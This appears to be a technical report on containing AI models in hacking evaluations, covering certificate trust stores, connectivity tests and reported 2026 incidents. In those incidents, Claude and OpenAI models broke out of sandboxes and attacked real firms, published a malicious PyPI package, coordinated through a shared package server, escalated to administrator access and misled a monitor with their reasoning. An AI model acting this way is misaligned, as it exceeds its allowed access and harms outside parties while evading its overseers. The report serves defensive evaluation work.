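The trust store matters only when the firewall has failed and the program checks certificates, but that case is still worth preparing for. If the store contains public roots, an open firewall produces no error, and a test can run for hours before anyone notices. Without those roots, the first ordinary request to a public site fails and leaves a message in the log. Many accidental contacts would begin with such a request, for example when an installer tries to fetch an update or a model looks up a company named in the exercise.

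A model can set its download tool to skip the certificate check. Many scanning and attack tools never check certificates, since their targets often have invalid ones. A model with administrator rights can also reinstall the public root certificates, which certificate authorities publish. Even without those rights, it can write a program that uses its own list of trusted roots. Locking the trust store's files on the attacker machine therefore achieves little.

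The check is more dependable on the target machines, which the model doesn't control at the start. For example, a simulated employee's computer might fetch software from a registry every hour. If its network is open by mistake and its programs accept only the exercise's root certificate, it will reject the public registry's certificate and log an error each time. That protection lasts until the model takes over the computer.

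Traffic that doesn't use TLS, such as ordinary DNS lookups and unencrypted web requests, is unaffected on any machine. SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote machine, encrypts its traffic but identifies servers by separate keys and doesn't use the trust store. If outbound traffic is open, a model can scan a public server, log in to it over SSH or attack an unencrypted service without getting a certificate error. Only the firewall rules described in the previous section prevent that.

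### Why a private certificate doesn't prove isolation

A private certificate doesn't prove that a network is sealed. Many companies use TLS interception to decrypt and inspect their employees' web traffic, and for this they install a private root certificate on each device, as Cloudflare's *Troubleshooting* explains for its own service. Those devices routinely receive privately signed certificates while connected to the real internet.

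If an intercepting proxy is in place, it answers the request for `https://example.com` with a certificate for `example.com` that it has signed itself. The download tool finds the proxy's root in its trust store, so it accepts the certificate and receives the real site's page without an error. Without the proxy, the tool would have rejected the site's own certificate because its trust store contains no public root. That error would have blocked the download and shown that the request had reached the real site.

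Cloudflare's sandboxes intercept HTTPS by default. When a sandbox starts, the system creates a temporary certificate authority and tries to make common programs accept it by adding it to the usual trust stores and changing settings for tools such as curl and Git. A separate setting controls internet access, so a sandbox can have both a private authority and an open internet connection.

A program inside such a sandbox that requests Wikipedia receives a certificate with Wikipedia's name, signed by a private certificate authority. A program in a TopGen exercise receives the same kind of certificate, although TopGen serves a stored copy of the site and the network may have no outside connection. The program therefore can't use the certificate to determine which situation it is in. When Anthropic's investigators asked Claude Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, it allowed for the possibility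 of an intercepting proxy but gave it little weight.

A certificate that chains to a genuine public root is much better evidence. The operators of a range don't have Wikipedia's private key, so they can't complete a handshake with its real certificate. If a program completes that handshake and checks the certificate against an authentic copy of the public roots, it has almost certainly reached the real site.

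Evaluators who need to intercept traffic, for instance to record encrypted connections between exercise machines, should give the proxy its own certificate authority. If name constraints limit the exercise's authority to `corp.test`, a program that enforces them will reject any certificate for `example.com` which that authority issues. If the program accepts a certificate for `example.com`, the certificate must have come from the proxy's authority or from another root that the operators failed to remove. Either is a reason to stop an offline test.

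Interception can make the certificate check stronger, because the proxy makes its own check when it connects to the destination. Cloudflare's corporate proxy, for example, shows an error page if an unknown authority issued the website's certificate. A proxy that accepted only the exercise's root would refuse every public site, and a model in the sandbox couldn't change the proxy's trust store without first breaking into the proxy. This check protects only traffic that passes through the proxy. The interception rules in Cloudflare's sandboxes cover ports 80 and 443, the standard ports for web traffic, so they don't apply to connections on other ports.

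## The Irregular exercises that were left connected to the internet

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but machines in the tests were connected to the internet.

Nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had escaped from a different test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By July 24 it had found three incidents, and on July 27 it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. By the time it published its findings on July 30, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had detected the attack.

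Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on July 29. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had exploited a basic vulnerability in a real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

On August 5, Meta disclosed its case, in which its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Irregular confirmed this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. *How Meta's AI breached a real-world corporate network* (Financial Express), citing The Information, reports that the model also made unauthorised changes to the company's internal systems. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Meta promising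 a full retrospective, but Meta doesn't appear to have published one, so most of what is known about the models' behaviour comes from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's search through its transcripts

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The other two involved an internal research model and Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

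The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the records. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, which occurred in seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity.

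The wider scan makes another overlooked set of transcripts much less likely, but its result depends on Claude recognising attacks. Anthropic tested a separate monitor, also based on Claude, on the transcripts of the July incidents. The monitor flagged the research model's run, but would probably have missed it if the model hadn't written that it had caused harm. The scan's conclusion also does not rule out less serious cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several that Anthropic disclosed later, including one in which Claude exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation.

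### What the models did

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company, and found a real business with a nearly identical name and a web application on the public internet. It downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped when the application's server no longer responded. Across the four runs, the model also extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

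When Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model, its answers identified the company as real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time they also included a claim that it had permission to access the system. Its reasoning was that the company must be part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with different evidence. With nothing changed, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of replays. A registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and in those replays the model mostly read pages or data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. A prompt that listed the permitted targets might therefore have prevented this attack, as Anthropic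 suggested in July.

The exercise shut down the research model's target partway through its run. The target machine was set to run for only 24 hours, but the runs in these incidents took up to 34 hours of active work. The model looked for its target elsewhere and scanned roughly 9,000 other machines. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet and that the neighbouring machines belonged to other contestants. It broke into one company's application with well-known techniques, such as reading credentials from an exposed debugging page, then downloaded files and installed a script for remote control.

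Later in the run, the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Later experiments make this look more like luck than the encouraging sign Anthropic took it for in its July report. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, though it might have stopped later in the other replays. In another experiment, the instructions let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

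The early Opus 4.6 model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an IP address that another machine was already using. It tried eight times to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this. The model then found a third party's machine on the internet, along with a file containing a password, and used the password to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to access, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

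In all three cases, the model turned to outside systems after making no progress on the intended target or losing access to it. The harness could check that the target still works and end the run if it doesn't. Ending such a run would lose little, since it no longer measures hacking skill. The check wouldn't have stopped Opus 4.7, whose target was still running.

### Where Irregular and Anthropic differ

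Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August, before Anthropic disclosed the January incident. The two companies agree that internet access was the main failure, but they describe the exercises differently.

| Question | Irregular | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How many scenarios were involved? | One, with the same underlying issue behind all the customers' disclosures | A different scenario for each of the three July incidents, and another challenge for the January one |
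| What did the instructions say about the target? | They gave its name and its internal addresses | They gave a target but didn't say which systems were in scope |
| Why was the internet reachable? | Someone made access available unintentionally | A misunderstanding between the companies, and a misconfiguration that neither knew about |
| How often did it lead to an attack? | In fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, with no total given | In seven runs |

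Irregular emphasises that nobody told the models to attack the real domain, while Anthropic emphasises that nobody told them not to attack it. These accounts of the instructions are compatible, because giving a model an internal address identifies the target without forbidding the model from looking elsewhere.

Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts are harder to reconcile on the number of scenarios. Irregular's focuses on the exercise with the company name, but that exercise can't explain the research model's scan of neighbouring machines or the package on PyPI. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, argued in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents. Anthropic's account is more convincing on this point because it describes a separate task for each incident.

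Withdrawing the faulty scenario would fix the problem if only one had an open network, but if several did, each needed checking. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own, and acknowledged that either company could have checked the internet connections beforehand or monitored the runs as they happened.

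### A fictional company with a real domain

Opus 4.7's attack on the real company depended on two mistakes. The network was open, and the name Irregular had invented for its fictional company matched a real domain. The match would have been harmless on a closed network, but here it gave the model an apparent reason to treat the real company's website as its target.

Irregular says that it normally checks whether an invented name belongs to an existing company or website, but missed this domain because it wasn't widely known. It attributes the match to a human oversight and warns that someone can register a matching domain after an exercise is designed. Woodward objected that these are different causes and that Irregular hasn't said which one applied. He noted that regularly rechecking names, as Irregular proposes, would directly address only a domain that became relevant later.

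A recheck could also find an older domain, if it used a better method than the original check. A lookup in the domain registration records can find obscure domains that a web search might miss, since web searches favour well-known sites. The check should cover common endings such as .com and .org, and similar spellings too. Irregular reports that one model reached a site with a somewhat similar name and found credentials that someone had posted there publicly. No list of variants will be complete, but a script can check the likely ones before each run. This takes very little effort, which matters when an evaluator has to complete thousands of runs in two or three days, as Irregular often does.

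A reserved ending avoids the need to check the exercise's own hostnames. Besides `.test`, internet standards reserve `.example` for documentation. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, set aside `.internal` for private networks in 2024. For a simulated company, `.internal` is the most natural choice, because real companies use it for their own machines.

However, a reserved ending protects only the hostname. If a company called Northgate Freight uses `northgatefreight.internal`, a model with internet access can still search for the company by name or try the same name with `.com`. Opus 4.7 found its victim by looking beyond the machine it had been given, so a reserved ending alone might not have prevented the attack. Reserved endings also make an exercise less realistic, because a company whose public website ends in `.test` is obviously fictional. A model that recognises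 this may behave differently from how it would in a real attack.

Evaluators who need a realistic public domain name can register one themselves. If the network is left open by mistake, a model that visits the domain reaches a server the evaluator owns. The server can also alert operators to the mistake if they give each run its own web address on it and record visits. The evaluator has to keep paying for the domain as long as anyone uses the exercise, and a model could still reach a similar domain that someone else owns.

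A private DNS server that never forwards public lookups is a useful second barrier, but a model on an open network can query a public DNS server instead. The research model didn't need DNS because it scanned the IP addresses around its target.

Software packages need the same treatment, because their names can also lead outside the exercise. In the Mythos 5 exercise, a document had instructions for the fictional company's employees to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI, so anyone could register the name. A private registry that handles every package request would keep such an attack inside the range. It would supply the packages that the exercise needs, accept uploads from the model, and report any other package as missing instead of querying the public registry. The simulated employees would then install the model's package from the private registry, and the evaluator could still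 measure whether the attack worked. However, the exercise's author has to stock the registry in advance, and it may lack an unusual tool that the model needs.

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet, and that a test without it may underestimate what a model could do after release. This argument is reasonable for some evaluations, but it doesn't justify the access in these runs, because the prompts told the models they were offline. If a test does need the internet, its designers have to decide which parts the model can use and state this in the prompt. A copied website or a stocked registry can often supply what the scenario needs, though building one takes more work than opening a connection.

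### Why reading transcripts was unlikely to reveal the fault

Irregular says that attacks on real systems occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Suppose the rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent. The chance that a single transcript contains no attack is then 0.9999, and the chance that none of *n* transcripts contains one is 0.9999ⁿ.

| Transcripts read | Chance of missing every attack |
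|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

A reviewer would therefore have to read about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a person normally works in a year. The real number of transcripts would be higher, because the rate was below 1 in 10,000 and reviewers make mistakes. If they recognised only half of the attacks, they would have to read about 60,000.

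Anthropic's first review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a reviewer would need to check about 70,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one affected run. This rate isn't directly comparable to Irregular's, because it covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while Irregular's covers only its advanced simulations.

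The attacks weren't spread evenly either, since four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same exercise. Suppose all the attacks came from one scenario that made up 1% of the runs. The rate within that scenario would be 1 in 100, and reading about 300 of its transcripts would be enough. But the reviewer wouldn't know which scenario to read, and reading 300 transcripts from each of 100 scenarios would again mean reading 30,000.

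Reading only part of each transcript wouldn't have helped much. Irregular says the attacks usually came late, after hundreds of turns. In the Opus 4.7 run described above, the model found the real company at action 1,816 of 2,074, so a reviewer who stopped after the first three-quarters would have seen only legitimate attacks on the intended target.

Automated monitoring can cover every run, but Irregular points out that existing tools flag most of the hacking the models are supposed to do. In an offline exercise, a monitor can avoid much of this problem by flagging every connection to a public address, whether or not it looks malicious. Network logs are better for this than transcripts, which may mention public addresses the model never contacted.

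Reviewers who read every transcript correctly can still miss an open network if no model attacks anyone through it. If models attack in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a batch of 5,000 runs has about a 61% chance of containing no attack. The reviewers could then find nothing wrong and use the same open network for the next batch.

A connectivity test checks directly for an open path, so it doesn't depend on what the model does. Before each run, a script on every machine in the exercise tries to look up a public domain name and to connect to an outside server that the evaluator owns, using both IPv4 and IPv6 and several ports. If any attempt succeeds, the harness does not start the model. The operators also need to confirm from an ordinary connection that the outside server works, because a broken server would make an open network look closed.

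The test has to run on the targets as well as on the attacker machine. The research model could reach the internet only by sending its traffic through its targets, and the early Opus 4.6 model had used the same path months earlier. A test from the attacker machine alone could have missed the internet access in both cases. Opus 4.7 ran its commands in a container with a direct connection, which a single request would have revealed.

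A successful test doesn't guarantee that the network will stay closed. Someone may change a setting during a run that lasts more than a day, so the script should repeat the test at intervals. The test can also miss a path that works only with credentials hidden in the exercise, such as those Mythos 5 used to reach the internet, so the exercise's author should list them for the script to try. In October 2026, US agencies advised operators to confirm that network allowlists, logging and shutdown controls work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

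The harness should save the test results with each run's network settings. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that an evaluator who later discovers a faulty configuration should be able to tell each customer which runs used it. With such a record, Anthropic could have found the January run without having an AI agent search the transcripts. The settings alone may not be enough, because they can look correct even when the network is misconfigured. A saved test result showing a successful outside connection would identify the affected run directly.

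## How Claude Mythos 5 misread real certificates

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 run the most worrying of the incidents in Irregular's exercises. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it. The model had seen plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet, including genuine certificates, but it interpreted the certificates as signs of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines why this happened and whether clearer evidence would have stopped the model.

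### From the exercise to the public registry

By its 30th action, Mythos 5 had found credentials in the exercise that let it connect to the real internet. It had also read the document with instructions for the fictional company's employees to install a package that wasn't on PyPI, and planned to upload its own package under that name. Anthropic doesn't know whether Irregular intended this as a solution, but finds it plausible.

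The model settled on this plan between actions 60 and 69. It spent most of the remaining run, which lasted 1,881 actions, trying to open a PyPI account. It needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. When it couldn't find a free number, it looked for money to buy one, including by trying credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. According to Anthropic, a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an evaluation.

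The model published three versions of the package, starting around action 1,400. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials to the package, and Mythos 5 used them to access that company's live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. The model was preparing a second malicious package when the session timed out.

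### What the model made of the certificates

Early on, at action 81, PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups made Mythos 5 suspect, correctly, that it was on the real internet. At the next action, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this suspicion. Anthropic reports that it gave two reasons: it didn't recognise the certificate authorities that secured its connections, and the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine.

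Neither reason was good. A model learns the names of certificate authorities mainly from its training data, and public CAs regularly create new intermediate certificates, so a genuine issuer's name may be missing from that data. The date was a weak reason too, because people always use a model after its training data ends. Checking the signatures against the public roots would have been more reliable, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its environment was real.

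Anthropic later paused the transcript at action 81 and asked the model how likely its target was to be real. It answered 5%, citing a certificate chain it considered fake and a simulated clock. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% at most. Across the cases where the model had admitted some chance of real harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time when asked why it was continuing, and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

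The internal research model, which lost its target in a different exercise, read the certificates correctly but wrongly decided that it was inside a sealed replica. It compared a root certificate in its trust store with the published fingerprint of the real one and found an exact match, which ruled out an impostor root with the same name. The services it contacted also presented genuine certificates. But the model gave more weight to a few oddities, such as replies that seemed too fast to have crossed the internet. When Anthropic replayed this stage of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

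Sound reasoning about a certificate can also mislead a model if its tools are simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, tested eight models on 100 invented hacking scenarios. The scenarios had no network, and another language model made up the output of every command. In one run, Mythos 5 reasoned that GitHub's certificate had a genuine signature, that no range could hold GitHub's private key, and that it must therefore be talking to the real GitHub. The argument would have been good on a real network, but the other model had made up the certificate. In another run, Mythos 5 concluded that the whole site, including the certificate, was simulated.

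In one of its runs, Claude Opus 5, a later model, considered the underlying problem that the message reporting a valid certificate might itself be fabricated. The researchers chose these excerpts for clarity, so they don't show how often models reason this way.

Mythos 5 also misinterpreted the date in AISI's study, where researchers asked it whether a software maintainer it had targeted was a real person. In 12% of answers, the model cited the year 2026, in the system clock or in the certificates' validity dates, as a reason to think the maintainer was simulated. In about 1%, it argued that several independent sources agreed on the date and that such agreement was typical of a good simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation.

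### Would clearer evidence have stopped it?

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed each tool output from the run in isolation to separate instances of the model and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly identified only about 1% of the outputs as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

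This comparison may exaggerate the bias. The separate instances didn't know that the output came from a hacking exercise or that the prompt had ruled out internet access, both of which were reasons to suspect a simulation. Anthropic also asked them directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, because the model's answers also shifted during the run in a way the evidence didn't justify. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in nearly 90% of answers. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package.

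In the next experiment, Anthropic restarted the run from action 67, just before the model committed to its plan, and let it continue for five turns. In some replays, it edited the preceding output to point more clearly to a real system or to a simulation, for example by adding real or fake certificate details. With evidence of a real system, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it saw. When the replays started from action 58, while the model was still exploring, the rate was between 74% and 89%, and the evidence again had no significant effect.

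In one replay, the model wrote that the package index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". It might therefore have gone ahead even if it had read the certificates correctly.

The model did change its behavior when Anthropic added one much blunter line to the output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and was neither an emulated service nor a replica. In these replays, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Evaluators can't easily use such a notice as a safeguard in an offline test, because any device that can identify a host as public could block the connection instead.

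AISI's results suggest that even direct statements don't always stop an attack. The researchers edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. With more edits, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

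The difference may be partly because Anthropic's notice was in the latest output, while AISI's edits were in a summary that was further back in the context with every turn. Another Anthropic experiment shows how quickly a warning can lose its effect. The investigators inserted a user message stating that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope, and varied how long before the harmful action it appeared.

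| Model's turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action partly because it has already started. An instruction at the start of a run could be more than a thousand actions old by the time it matters, so it might be better for the harness to repeat the scope regularly, perhaps with every command's output. It is unknown whether a reminder would still work after the model had seen it hundreds of times.

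All of Anthropic's percentages for Mythos 5 come from replays of one run. Anthropic warns that its edits and simulated replies can't reproduce the original environment perfectly. A replay also keeps the earlier part of the transcript, so any harmful behaviour there may encourage more. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the absolute rates.

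### What the model believed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It has since said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. Written reasoning may leave out things that influence the model, and the model's answers to later questions depend on how the questions are worded. For example, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

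Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated when taking 234 actions, and for 44 of those, the tool's text indicated that the environment was real. The tool can invent explanations, so this is only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was dishonest.

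Training may have contributed. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. Anthropic found no single root cause, but Mythos 5's final training left out some environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, which Anthropic now considers a mistake.

Newer models do better but still have this problem. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise in which the only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were correct, it is hard to predict from this exercise what they would do on a real network. A model that treats a simulation as permission to take such actions is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes a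 real network for a simulated one.

### How the model's reasoning misled a monitor

The offline monitor that Anthropic tested on the July transcripts flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning. That reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor classified the activity as acceptable on that basis. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

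Removing the reasoning from every transcript could hide other attacks, such as the internal research model's, which the monitor caught largely because the model admitted the harm. An evaluator could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person examine any run it flags either time. This would double the monitoring cost, which is probably acceptable for tests with the usual filters off.

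The monitor also needs facts that don't come from the model. An alert on any connection to a public address could have stopped this run around action 30, however convincing the model's explanation was. In Anthropic's tests, monitors it built later to block sandbox escapes as they happen also caught this behaviour reliably.

### Certificates as evidence of a simulation

A private certificate authority gives a model some real evidence that it is in an exercise, especially if the authority's name is unfamiliar and every server uses it. In a test of hacking skill this reveals little, because the evaluator has often already told the model that it's in an exercise, as Anthropic did in the prompt for this run. It matters more in a test of whether a model behaves well when it thinks the consequences are real. AISI faced this problem with later Claude models, which attacked outsiders less often than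 Mythos 5 but also recognised more often that someone was testing their behaviour. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

The larger danger arises when the network is open by mistake. Mythos 5 correctly concluded that the fictional company was simulated, but wrongly extended that conclusion to the real internet. A private certificate authority could encourage the same mistake, because a model that has already seen several exercise servers with unfamiliar issuers may assume that a real website with an unfamiliar issuer is also part of the exercise. This is more likely in ranges that copy public websites, where a model has good reason to think that a certificate for PyPI might be an imitation.

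Removing the private authority wouldn't solve this, since Mythos 5 misread genuine public certificates. It would be better not to make the model judge what is real. If name constraints limit the exercise's authority to `corp.test`, the evaluator can state in the prompt that every web server in scope has a certificate from that authority and that all others are off limits, even if they appear to be simulated. The model then needs to check only the issuer and the name. This rule is about permission, and reminders about permission affected both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 much more than evidence of realism did. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule with a model. Evaluators would also have to list the addresses of any targets that don't use TLS.

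The prompt could also give the current date and explain that it is later than the model's training data. This is easy to do but may not help much. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, a model noted that the environment's date was August 2026, but assumed the real year was 2025 and argued that certificates on the real internet would have 2025 dates.

A program can use the same evidence more reliably than the model can. In a range that imitates public addresses, a successful connection to one of those addresses doesn't show whether the network is open, because the range's own server may have answered. The connectivity test can check the server's certificate against an authentic list of public roots, and if the check succeeds for a site such as PyPI, the network is open. The test script has to bring its own list of roots and delete it before the model gets access.

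## The package proxy that OpenAI's agents used to get out

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluations reached the internet by sending requests through an internal server that supplied software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and it had no direct path to the internet, which is what a connectivity test looks for.

### OpenAI's research environment

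OpenAI ran each training or evaluation task in its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python. A separate system controlled the container's network access, with rules that varied by task. Containers that needed software got it from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory keeps copies of packages and downloads missing ones from the public registries. Some tasks could also read web pages through a service called WebCache, which applied central rules to each request.

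OpenAI intended most agents to work alone, but their containers could contact the same Artifactory server, and many of them used the same login. The most detailed study of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR and Redwood Research. They explain that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users from one another, so an agent could see which packages other agents were installing. The minimal permissions needed to install a package were also enough to leave a message.

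The evaluation in July was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, the model has to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the vulnerability doesn't give access to the flag. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks.

### From a missing file to administrator access

The problem began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the server. On May 12, another agent lacked a file it needed and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to write their own. The shared login already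 let them write to the server, so they didn't need a software flaw to do this.

On May 26, agents used a flaw to make Artifactory send requests to any outside host, which the first agent had failed to do. They relied partly on what others had posted. Agents also misused WebCache that day. They found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed, used them to create a repository, and set up a program on Hugging Face's hosting service that relayed their requests. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but the activity shows that WebCache let agents send data as well as read pages. Hawk's default rule, which permits only requests that fetch data, would have blocked the creation of the repository.

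A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the later incidents didn't know how significant what the team had seen was. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. According to this chronology, OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model on June 11, and the model had access to the same server and its messages.

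On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used another unknown flaw to turn the shared login into administrator access. They created their own accounts and installed extensions that let them run commands on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool detected port scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

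This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack, because responders already knew that the agents were communicating and that the package server had become a network path. The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded Artifactory late on July 4. On July 5, responders found the unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline.

OpenAI then rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared login from new tasks, blocked the functions the agents had exploited, and reported the flaw to JFrog. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7, but sandboxes could still contact the rebuilt server, which could still contact the internet.

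JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security, and notes that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. The incident is poor support for that argument, because an agent used the rebuilt server to reach a public website just after midnight UTC on July 8, about three hours after the earliest run in the records that Wijk and colleagues examined.

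### The refused connection on July 9

On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine in which its sandbox ran. A second agent did the same later that night, then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

The controls had worked as OpenAI intended. The agent couldn't get past them even as an administrator of the virtual machine, evidently because OpenAI enforced them outside the machine. The table shows why this wasn't enough to contain the agent.

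| Connection | Did the rules permit it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine to a public website | No | The test was supposed to be offline |
| Virtual machine to Artifactory | Yes | Tasks had to install packages |
| Artifactory to a public website | Yes | Artifactory had to download packages |

Each permission was reasonable by itself, but together they formed a path to the internet. A firewall that checks one connection at a time would have recorded a sandbox contacting the package server and the package server contacting an outside site, both of which happened in normal use. Artifactory was what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its access for a user who lacks that access.

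A connectivity test from the sandbox wouldn't have revealed this path, because the test's direct connections would have failed just as the agent's did. Evaluators can also run the test from every service that the sandbox can contact. The test would have reached the internet from Artifactory, showing that a single flaw in that server could put the agents online.

A private certificate authority wouldn't have raised an alarm either. The agent's tools connected only to Artifactory, so they had no public certificate to check. Artifactory made the outside connection and checked the website's certificate itself. It has to accept public root certificates to download from public registries, so removing those roots from the sandbox doesn't affect requests that go through Artifactory.

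The refused connection was a warning sign, but OpenAI hasn't reported that it triggered an alert. The alert that finally led to a shutdown came ten days later. Failed connections from a container are often harmless, because ordinary programs check for updates. A connection attempt from the virtual machine running the container is harder to explain as routine, so it should trigger a separate alert.

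According to the technical report of August 26, Artifactory made the outside requests for the models, so separating the other machines wouldn't have closed this path. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) had said that the models moved through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access, which suggested that better separation between machines would have contained them.

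### The attack on Hugging Face

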